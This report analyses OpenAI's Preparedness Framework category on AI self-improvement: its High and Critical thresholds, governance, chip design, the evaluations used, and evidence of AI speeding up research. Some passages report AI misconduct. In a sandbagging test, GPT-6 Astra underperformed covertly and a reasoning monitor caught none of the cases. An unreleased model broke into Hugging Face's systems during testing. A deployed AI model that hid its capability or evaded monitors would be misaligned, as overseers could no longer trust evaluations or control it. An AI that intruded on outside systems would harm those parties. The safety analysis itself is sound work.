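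OpenAI does give a reason for including the misalignment safeguards under cybersecurity. A model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off environments), and OpenAI could then no longer track any other risk. A model that reaches High in both cybersecurity and self-improvement therefore needs these safeguards anyway. The gap matters only for a model that is good at AI research but not at hacking, which is possible but perhaps unlikely, since both depend heavily on programming.

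Two other passages also narrow the gap. In the part on research categories, OpenAI lists a potential requirement, in response to long-range autonomy, for a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in any tracked category. A general rule also requires every model at High to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before deployment. Neither passage specifies which misalignment safeguards a model with High self-improvement needs, so OpenAI has more room for judgement here than in cybersecurity.

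### The Critical threshold

A model reaches Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. Either of two indicators is enough.

The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". Such an agent would work through long tasks by itself and decide what to investigate and what the results mean, which goes beyond the engineering work in the High threshold. OpenAI does not say whether "superhuman" means better than a typical scientist or the best one, or how it would test for this. It is a leading indicator because OpenAI could discover such an agent before the agent had sped anything up.

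The lagging indicator is based on results and requires the model to cause "a generational model improvement" in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must continue for several months. OpenAI counts calendar time, regardless of how many people or chips were involved. But the model must cause the improvement, so a laboratory that went faster only by hiring more people would not meet the test.

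OpenAI's example of this is going from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks. Four weeks is meant to be a fifth of the ordinary time, which implies that the step would normally take about 20 weeks. That roughly matches the actual gap of nearly 19 weeks between the release of the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024 and the release of o3 on 16 April 2025.

However, most of those 19 weeks were in 2025, although the baseline is meant to be progress in 2024. Other dates also give different limits:

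| From | To | Gap | One fifth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 preview, 12 September 2024 | o3 announcement, 20 December 2024 | 14 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| o1 full release, 5 December 2024 | o3 release, 16 April 2025 | 19 weeks | 3.8 weeks |
| o1 preview, 12 September 2024 | o3 release, 16 April 2025 | 31 weeks | 6.2 weeks |

The four-week figure best fits the full release dates of o1 and o3, but OpenAI does not state which dates it used. It also does not define a "generational" improvement beyond this example, so someone has to judge whether a later improvement is as large as the one from o1 to o3.

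The faster pace must last several months, which prevents a single lucky discovery from counting but also delays the result. If "several" means three, then at five times the 2024 pace those months would bring as much progress as 15 months did at the 2024 pace, or about three steps the size of o1 to o3. OpenAI could say that its models had met the lagging indicator only after all that progress, so only the leading indicator could give advance warning.

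A laboratory could also meet the lagging indicator without full automation, so the indicator is in one way easier to meet than the phrase "fully automated" suggests. Suppose AI takes over the work that used to fill 80% of the time between two models and finishes it almost instantly, while people do the remaining 20% at their old speed. The laboratory then needs one fifth of the original time, so progress is five times as fast.

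OpenAI warns that at this level, new capabilities and risks could appear too quickly for its current oversight to find and reduce them, including the risk of losing control of the AI system itself. Its listed safeguard is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI lists the same halt at Critical for the other two categories. However, a separate clause lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection.

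The term "self-reinforcing" is a paraphrase and appears in neither version of the framework. The nearest wording is in a footnote to the 2023 version, which describes an intelligence explosion as "a runaway process of self-improvement". Version 2 does not have that footnote, and its closest phrase is "recursively self improving". OpenAI has described self-improvement as a loop elsewhere. In September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among the company's goals.

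### Who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold?

OpenAI applies the framework to every frontier model it plans to release, and to agents that only its own staff use if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. Covering internal use matters for self-improvement because a model can speed up OpenAI's research for months before any customer has access to it.

The process begins with automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a team of safety leaders from different parts of the company. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a study by outside experts.

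The group considers all the available evidence, including how reliable the tests are, rather than deciding automatically from the scores. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better prompts or give the model better tools.

If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, further tests of the safeguards, or stronger protection.

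OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also act without the group's participation. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can renew the members' one-year terms. The advisers therefore depend on leadership for their positions, and only the board can overrule leadership. This weakness applies to every category, but it may matter most for self-improvement. A model that speeds up research is valuable to OpenAI as soon as staff start using it, so the company has a strong reason to keep it running while the group deliberates. OpenAI may ask outside organisations to test a model or its safeguards, but version 2 gives them no power to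 block a decision.

The 2023 version also assigned a Preparedness team to run the tests and send a monthly report to the advisory group, leadership and the board. Version 2 does not assign these tasks to the team by name. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

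### Which version is in force?

Version 2 still applies in December 2026, although OpenAI has been planning to change it since the summer. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. There was early evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

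The press described this as a rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) added that most of the document dates back to 2023. That is reasonable for the overall structure, including the advisory group and the idea of thresholds that trigger safeguards, but OpenAI wrote the current AI Self-improvement category and both of its thresholds for the 2025 version.

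OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3, and it still uses version 2. In September, when OpenAI explained how it had assessed Astra's hacking ability, it used the Critical threshold from version 2, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The 2023 threshold referred to "all software projects". Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wants to require before large training runs continue. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still assesses models in the same three tracked categories.

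The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 did not replace the Preparedness Framework either. OpenAI (2026) said when introducing the new document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It does not seem to have done so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released them while version 2 was still in force.

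## Does designing chips count as AI self-improvement under the framework?

Designing chips probably counts only in part as AI self-improvement under the framework. OpenAI's entry on AI Self-improvement does not mention chips or hardware, so the answer depends on how one reads the definition and the thresholds. The definition is broad enough to include chip design, but a model that only designs circuits would not meet the High threshold and could reach Critical only through the lagging indicator. The tests OpenAI uses for this category also do not cover circuit design.

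### The case for including chips

OpenAI defines the category by an effect, the acceleration of AI research, and does not limit how a model may produce it. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a model designs a chip that shortens a five-day experiment to four days, the team learns the result a day sooner. A more efficient training method could save the same day, so it would be odd to count only the training method.

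OpenAI's 2023 example of a method that doubles what a laboratory gets from its computing power also supports counting chip design as self-improvement. A chip that does twice as much work with the same electricity would be worth about as much as that method to a laboratory short of electricity.

The lagging indicator is the best argument for counting chip design as self-improvement. It requires a model to make progress five times as fast as in 2024 but does not specify how. Suppose AI-written software makes progress three times as fast, and AI-designed chips make it another 1.7 times as fast. Together they make progress 5.1 times as fast, which is enough for Critical if it lasts several months. The software speedup alone is not enough. Whether chip design counts could therefore determine if OpenAI has to halt development.

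The harm OpenAI wants to prevent is also the same whether a dangerous model arrives a year early because of better chips or for some other reason.

It would be a stretch to fit chips under the High threshold, for which OpenAI requires an impact "equivalent to" giving every researcher a good assistant. More computing power also helps every researcher, but a researcher with twice as many chips still has to write the code, find the bugs and interpret the results, which is the work an assistant would take over. Enough extra computing power might be worth as much as an assistant, but OpenAI doesn't explain how to compare the two.

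### The case against

Both thresholds describe people who do AI research, a research engineer for High and a research scientist in the leading indicator for Critical. A model that shrinks a multiplier by 15% is instead doing the work of a chip designer, who may know little about how to train an AI model.

OpenAI has a separate team for this work, called AI for Chips. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, AI for Chip Design* describes the team's aim as helping engineers develop better chips in less time. The team combines chip expertise with research and model training, but semiconductor engineers will use its tools. The High threshold requires an effect on every researcher, and most of OpenAI's researchers would work much as before even if all those engineers had an excellent AI assistant.

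Chip design is also at most one part of the "fully automated AI R&D" that defines the Critical threshold. If a model designed every circuit in a new chip while people still chose the experiments, wrote the training code and judged the results, AI R&D would be far from fully automated.

This conflicts with the lagging indicator, which a laboratory could meet while people still do some of the work. OpenAI writes that Critical is "defined as either" the leading or the lagging indicator, so meeting one should be enough, even without full automation. But an indicator is normally evidence of something else, in this case full automation. On that reading, someone could argue that a speedup from chips is misleading evidence, because it shows little about whether a model can do research.

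OpenAI created the category out of concern about "hard-to-track" acceleration, and that concern also applies less well to chips. A laboratory can change its training code in an afternoon, and outsiders may never find out. A new chip requires a manufacturer, a supply of memory and somewhere to install it, so many people will know about it long before it trains or runs a model. It may still be hard to tell how much of the chip's advantage came from AI.

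The argument against counting chip design as AI self-improvement is convincing for the High threshold and the leading indicator, because both describe a kind of worker that a circuit optimiser does not resemble. It is weaker for the lagging indicator, which measures results.

### What OpenAI tests

In practice, the classification begins with test scores. OpenAI introduced its current set of five self-improvement tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier 2026 model, and used them again in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It wanted realistic tasks that a model has to carry out from start to finish. Models were also nearing the maximum score on one older test, and another contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

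| Test | What the model must do | Role of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments | None |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast programs for OpenAI's own hardware | The model programs a finished chip |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model in less time | Fixed: one Nvidia H100 GPU |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Turn a raw open-source model into a more capable one | Fixed: one Nvidia H100 GPU |
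| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve machine-learning competition problems | The model uses the GPUs it receives |

The debugging test contains 41 bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without hints about what to look for. OpenAI expects debugging to give an early sign of research ability because it mostly requires searching through a lot of information, not building new infrastructure. The debugging test is the only one of the five for which the card's text mentions an indicative threshold, a score suggesting that a model may have reached High.

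In NanoGPT, the score is the fraction of training time that the model saves. If the original recipe takes 60 minutes to reach the target and the model's recipe takes 30, the score is 0.5. The best human solution scores about 0.72, which means it trains roughly 3.6 times as fast as the original. A GPU twice as fast would also halve the training time, but the rules allow only one H100, so the test excludes gains from better chips.

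PostTrainBench Lite gives the AI five hours to improve a small pretrained model, which has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The 12 tasks combine three small models with four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. The AI chooses the training data and method, runs the training and decides what to try next. It scores 0 if the small model gets no better and 1 if the small model matches a version that its developer has already trained to follow instructions. For example, if the original small model gets 40% of the questions right and the developer's version gets 80%, a result of 60% earns a score of 0.5.

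MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems, many of them from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. One comes from a 2025 contest on virtual cells. The AI can submit up to three solutions and see their scores, so it can learn from its first attempts.

KernelGen 1P is the only test that concerns OpenAI's hardware, presumably Jalapeño. The model receives reference materials, a programming environment and tests of correctness and speed, and must write a kernel that gives the right answers faster than an existing one. It may not move the calculation to another processor or fake the timing.

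Writing kernels resembles the circuit work in that the model has to understand how data moves through a chip, and software rejects its mistakes and measures its improvements. But a kernel runs on a chip that already exists, so the model never changes a register, proves two circuits equivalent or deals with wires that are too long. KernelGen 1P therefore measures work in the software loop.

### How a model could improve chips without changing its scores

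Suppose OpenAI trains a model that can shrink any arithmetic circuit by 30% but is no better than its predecessor at anything else. It would find the same bugs, write the same kernels and train small models just as fast, so all five scores would stay the same, even though the model could be very valuable to a chipmaker.

OpenAI wants its evaluations to have few false alarms (high precision) and few missed cases (high recall). Whether the current tests have a gap in recall depends on whether chip design counts as self-improvement. If it does, the tests could miss a model that speeds up research only through hardware.

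Besides the scores, the Capabilities Report includes any noteworthy observations that affect how the Safety Advisory Group should interpret the scores. An OpenAI employee could add the AMD results to the report, and the group could then ask for a closer study. But someone has to decide that the results are relevant. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend nothing further.

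For a general-purpose model, this gap is probably small. The skills that help a model rewrite a circuit, such as careful reasoning about code and persistence after failed attempts, also help it debug an experiment. OpenAI's newest model improved sharply on the open-source processor tests even though it isn't specialised for chip design. A large advance in chip design will therefore often come with higher scores on other tests.

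The gap could be larger for a specialized model such as the planned GPT-Synopsys. In a footnote to the framework, OpenAI says that a model fine-tuned from one below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. Whether better chip design is such an increase depends on whether designing chips counts as AI self-improvement, which the framework leaves open. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, so it could require a full assessment of GPT-Synopsys.

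OpenAI could add a hardware test to the five tests above by using a stricter version of its existing open-source processor test.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written similar thresholds for AI R&D. The table compares OpenAI's thresholds with those in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) and version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its row shows an earlier rule, not the current one.

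| Company | Threshold based on a job | Threshold based on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research engineer's assistant (High); superhuman research scientist (Critical) | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months |
| Anthropic | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automates any Google research team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

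None of these thresholds mentions hardware. In all three cases, a chip-designing model fits the job-based threshold poorly and the pace-based threshold better.

Anthropic measured progress in effective training compute, which combines the amount of calculation used to train a model with the efficiency of the training method. Better chips increase the amount of calculation, so they would have counted directly. OpenAI instead measures the time between model generations, so better chips count only if they lead to the next model arriving sooner.

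Anthropic's threshold was also lower, at twice the past rate instead of five times, so a moderate gain from chips could have been enough to reach it sooner. If software had already raised the pace to 1.7 times the past rate, chips would have needed to add only about 18% to reach the threshold (2 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 1.18).

Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "any team", and it is unclear whether that includes a chip-design team. Google designs its own AI chips, and its chip designers arguably work on improving AI. If they count as researchers, a model that replaced a whole chip-design team might meet the threshold without doing any other AI research. OpenAI's wording supports that reading less because it requires an effect on every researcher.

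### Does the AMD work count?

Jalapeño is the easier case because the added computing power goes to OpenAI. OpenAI describes the AMD work as progress on "third-party hardware". AMD's engineers are not OpenAI researchers, so help for them does not count towards High. The work can affect OpenAI's research only later, if OpenAI buys GPUs that contain the new circuits.

Other laboratories can buy the same GPUs, so the work may also speed up AI research at OpenAI's competitors. The definition of AI Self-improvement covers "AI research" in general, and the lagging indicator does not make clear whether a competitor's progress counts. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, both its own models, but the wording does not require the improved model to come from OpenAI. Under a literal reading, OpenAI's model could meet the indicator by making a competitor's progress five times as fast. OpenAI would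 struggle to measure that because it cannot see how a competitor spends its time or which GPUs caused the speedup.

The framework covers OpenAI's models and how the company deploys them, not the circuits those models produce. A customer project requires a new assessment of a model only if it changes the conditions of use so much that the previous assessment no longer applies. OpenAI gives fine-tuning and significant new features as examples. Using an already assessed model to rewrite AMD's circuits would probably not require a new assessment, but connecting a specially trained model to a full set of chip-design tools might.

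OpenAI can stop running a model or restrict who uses it, but AMD would still have the improved circuits. The security controls required at High would not affect a design that a customer already has.

### An interpretation

On the reading that best fits the text, chip design can contribute to AI Self-improvement but is not enough for High, and it counts towards Critical when it speeds up AI progress. On this reading, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group should see the Jalapeño and AMD results because they are evidence about the pace of progress, but they do not bring a model closer to being a research engineer. The group could reasonably interpret the text differently.

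The framework doesn't specify how to divide the credit for a chip. In the earlier example, software made progress three times as fast and new chips added a factor of 1.7. But people also design the memory, network and layout of those chips. If AI was responsible for only a tenth of the chips' 70% gain, its share is 7%, and the model has sped up progress by 3 × 1.07 ≈ 3.2 times, well below the Critical threshold. If OpenAI credits the model with the whole gain because it helped to design the chips, the speedup is 3 × 1.7 = 5.1 times, which is above the threshold.

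OpenAI could resolve much of this by stating whether "AI R&D" includes hardware and how it would measure how much a model contributed to a chip's improvement. Until it does, the Safety Advisory Group has to decide both questions case by case.

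## How close are OpenAI's models to the framework's two thresholds?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rated the model below the High threshold for AI Self-improvement. OpenAI's reports on its own research suggest that its models were close to that threshold by then and may have crossed it by November. The Critical threshold is further away. People still choose what OpenAI researches. Its base models have lately improved about seven times as fast as before, but nobody has shown how much of that speedup came from AI.

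### OpenAI's ratings

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a score of 78.05% on its research-debugging test, or 32 of the 41 bugs. Astra scored higher than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the score that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability. That score can't be higher than 41 bugs, so Astra was at most nine bugs short.

OpenAI also found Astra strong at writing kernels and better than Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model. The company cautions that the second result does not show that Astra can design and operate a frontier-scale training run. Ideas that help a small model may not work on a large one.

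Sol scored lower than Astra on debugging, so it was also below the indicative score. GPT-5.5 is older and weaker than both, and it would be odd if OpenAI had rated it High and then rated its successors lower. This reasoning does not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra because it is more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It averaged about twice its predecessor's score on one of OpenAI's processor-design tasks, and a much smaller improvement in debugging could raise it above the indicative score.

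A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can fail a task on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a software-engineering test and to hide that it was doing so. A second AI that read Astra's written reasoning caught none of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. There is no sign that Astra held back in the self-improvement tests, but the result is a good reason to look at what the models do in real work as well as in tests.

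### How OpenAI's researchers use AI

Three days after the Astra system card, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As of mid-August, AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person in the research organisation worked. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the people worked.

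OpenAI's figure measures how long agents ran, and an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. The figure therefore doesn't support Kahn's (2026) claim, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets it better, as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace.

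The use of agents is uneven but growing fast. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. The median had reached $2,400 by 18 November, when OpenAI published its second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached as much as $23,000 a day.

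There are signs that the agents help. During 2026, attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, and one team stopped holding them. Each active experimenter also ran more experiments in August than in any month since January 2025, when OpenAI began counting. That increase is harder to interpret because OpenAI also had much more computing power by then, which lets researchers run more experiments even without help from AI.

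In October, without human help, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the November report. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference.

The doubling since March is impressive, but the tasks may have changed too. Researchers who come to trust an agent may give it harder work, in which case the figures understate its progress. They may also learn which jobs it does well and stop giving it the others, which would make the figures overstate its progress.

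### Do these figures already describe the High threshold?

A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The reports on OpenAI's research are more direct evidence of this than the tests, because they cover the researchers' actual work.

If researchers shared the agents evenly, each would have 3.1 agents working full time. Together, those agents would match one assistant if each were about a third as productive per hour as a human engineer (1 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 0.32). Researchers do not share them evenly, and the threshold refers to every researcher. But the median researcher's spending rose about fourfold between August and November, so heavy use is no longer limited to a few enthusiasts.

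A good engineer would complete far more than 46% of three-hour tasks and 25% of inference coding jobs. Whether a less reliable assistant can have the same impact depends largely on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten three-hour tasks and it completes 46% of them, which saves 13.8 hours before checking. If checking takes half an hour per task, the researcher still saves 8.8 hours. If it takes an hour and a half, the researcher loses 1.2 hours. Researchers who give agents more work every month probably find that checking is quick enough, though enthusiasm or pressure from managers could also explain some of the growth.

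In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once. This is weaker evidence against High than it may seem, because a human assistant also asks questions and takes corrections, and the threshold does not require the assistant to work alone.

OpenAI could announce an automated intern and rate Astra below High in the same week without contradicting itself, because an intern is junior to a mid-career engineer and needs better-defined tasks.

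That rating was defensible in September, when OpenAI's evidence on success rates ended in July and its tests still showed a shortfall. By November the case for High was stronger, at least for the parts of research that agents do well. The weak results on inference code are the best remaining argument against a High rating, because this is the kind of work research engineers do. OpenAI could answer much of this question by asking researchers how much longer their projects would take with only the tools of 2024. A better method would be to assign some tasks at random to people working without agents.

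A High rating would change little at OpenAI in the short run. The framework lists only security controls for High self-improvement, and OpenAI had already tightened security around Astra because of its hacking ability. The rating would matter mainly as a warning that OpenAI's models were getting closer to the Critical threshold.

### Could a model replace OpenAI's research scientists?

The leading indicator for the Critical threshold is a superhuman research-scientist agent, which OpenAI does not claim to have. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it wrote that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

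OpenAI also sorted its agents' output, measured in tokens, by type of work. It used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. All types grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. That small share is limited evidence that people still make the high-level decisions. A decision to drop a line of research may take one sentence, while the code for a single experiment takes thousands of lines, so agents could make most of the decisions and still produce very few planning tokens. OpenAI's statement that people make these decisions is stronger evidence.

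AI has nevertheless moved beyond writing code for experiments. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for an OpenAI model. Supervising a run means noticing that something has gone wrong and working out why, which takes some of a researcher's judgement but is still far from deciding what the run should test.

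### The record of pretraining loss

The lagging indicator is about results, so a speedup could meet it even if people still make the main decisions. The most dramatic evidence of a speedup comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

A model that has finished only this stage is called a base model. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens that it did not see in training. The overall loss, also called log-perplexity, would be 0 for a perfect predictor and 0.69 for a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half.

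In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this measure since GPT-3.5 and argued that laboratories should use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He regards most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. The differences look small because many tokens are easy for any model, so most of the improvement has to come from the hard ones.

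METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 models on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new pace, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace.

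Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power. OpenAI's Pachocki predicts further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the new pace, a laboratory would reduce loss from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the old pace.

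The record has some technical weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. He also notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change could hide some of the progress made around 2024. It could not produce the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

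### Why a sevenfold speedup does not meet the fivefold test

The sevenfold increase in pace doesn't show that OpenAI has met the lagging indicator, even though it exceeds the fivefold threshold and has lasted for several months. The indicator measures how quickly whole models improve, uses 2024 as its baseline, and counts only improvement that an AI model caused.

Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, makes this point and includes Anthropic's own loss curve. This gap in the measure matters especially here because reinforcement learning was central to the framework's example, the step from o1 to o3. A laboratory could repeat that step in four weeks on the same base model without changing the model's pretraining loss.

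According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indices, ECI and MCI, stayed on trend when loss did not, and METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December. They hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If a model gains little from writing out more reasoning, a better base model may not lead to equally better results. METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports, so the question remains open. But as long as the indices stay on trend, it is hard to argue that whole models are improving five times as fast.

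The sevenfold figure is also large partly because the earlier pace was slow. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. If the loss had fallen by 0.05 a year instead of 0.022 before 2026, the recent pace would be a threefold speedup.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on ECI, its index of overall model capability across many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. Because the framework's baseline is progress in 2024, the choice of months could decide whether a model is Critical. If progress ran at 1 unit a year until April and 1.9 units a year afterwards, the average for 2024 was about 1.7 units, and the Critical threshold, five times the average,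 is 8.4 units a year. If the baseline were only the first three months, the threshold would be 5 units a year.

There is also no estimate of how much AI contributed to the fall in loss. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have done any of the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this account, once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply all the delayed ideas and use the computing power it had built up. The timing fits, since Spud arrived close to the bend in the curve. gw does not claim that this is definitely the cause but argues that it should be the leading hypothesis until someone offers a better one.

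The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a similar doubt about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The rate at which OpenAI's models improved roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's rate did the same in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later than OpenAI, could explain the later doubling, though many people attribute it to coding agents.

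AI may also have made a real contribution alongside these factors. For example, if delayed ideas and extra chips made the loss fall 3.5 times as fast and AI assistance doubled that, it would fall seven times as fast overall. OpenAI's figures on agent use make some contribution from AI likely, especially after June, but the acceleration began in February. In March, agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, so they probably did not start the acceleration, though they may be helping to sustain it.

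The threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy explicitly requires that faster progress plausibly come from AI and not from more computing power. Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Even if Cotra is right, a twofold speedup at Anthropic is well short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's framework.

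### Is the Critical threshold any good?

The May 2026 LessWrong post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argued that the Critical threshold comes too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI has since published most of the data above, some of which is relevant to these arguments.

The post takes "several months" to mean six and concludes that about three years of progress would accumulate before OpenAI had to stop. The correct figure is 2.5 years, because six months at five times the normal pace bring 30 months of progress. Three years of progress would take a little over seven months. Correcting this error does not make the threshold more defensible, though, because the calculation also assumes that progress jumps straight from the normal pace to five times that pace. If the pace instead rose steadily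 over six months before reaching five times normal, it would average three times normal during the rise and add another 18 months of progress, for a total of four years.

A twofold threshold, the one favored in the post, would leave much less time for problems to build up. Six months at twice the normal pace would bring 12 months of progress, six more than usual. At five times the normal pace, the same period would bring 30 months of progress, 24 more than usual.

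OpenAI does not have to wait for the lagging indicator, because the leading indicator can trigger the same response. According to the post, the leading indicator would also come too late, since a model would already have to do AI research better than the best humans. That is one reading of "superhuman", and OpenAI could choose a stricter one. OpenAI can also act without either indicator, as it did in July 2026 when it paused some reinforcement learning for about two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But that pause was a response to a security incident, and a gradual acceleration might never produce such a clear occasion to stop.

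The post objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, and adds that even the best-measured trend is very uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for the efficiency of pretraining methods has a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. The post therefore suggests that this uncertainty might hide a fivefold acceleration.

That claim is too strong for pretraining, since a fivefold change is larger than a threefold range. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and a trend two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for others. If researchers can detect a change of that size, they should be able to detect a fivefold one, at least after enough models have come out. They cannot yet say how much of the change AI caused, and the post is right that the framework offers no method for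 this.

Pachocki's proposal to use pretraining loss would replace laboratories' judgement about generations with a number. However, Mowshowitz notes that tokenizers and training data differ between companies, which makes their losses hard to compare, and a limit on loss alone would not restrict reinforcement learning. An index such as ECI would cover the whole model. OpenAI included such an index among the measures of research output in its November report, so it could restate the lagging indicator as a rate of increase on that index.

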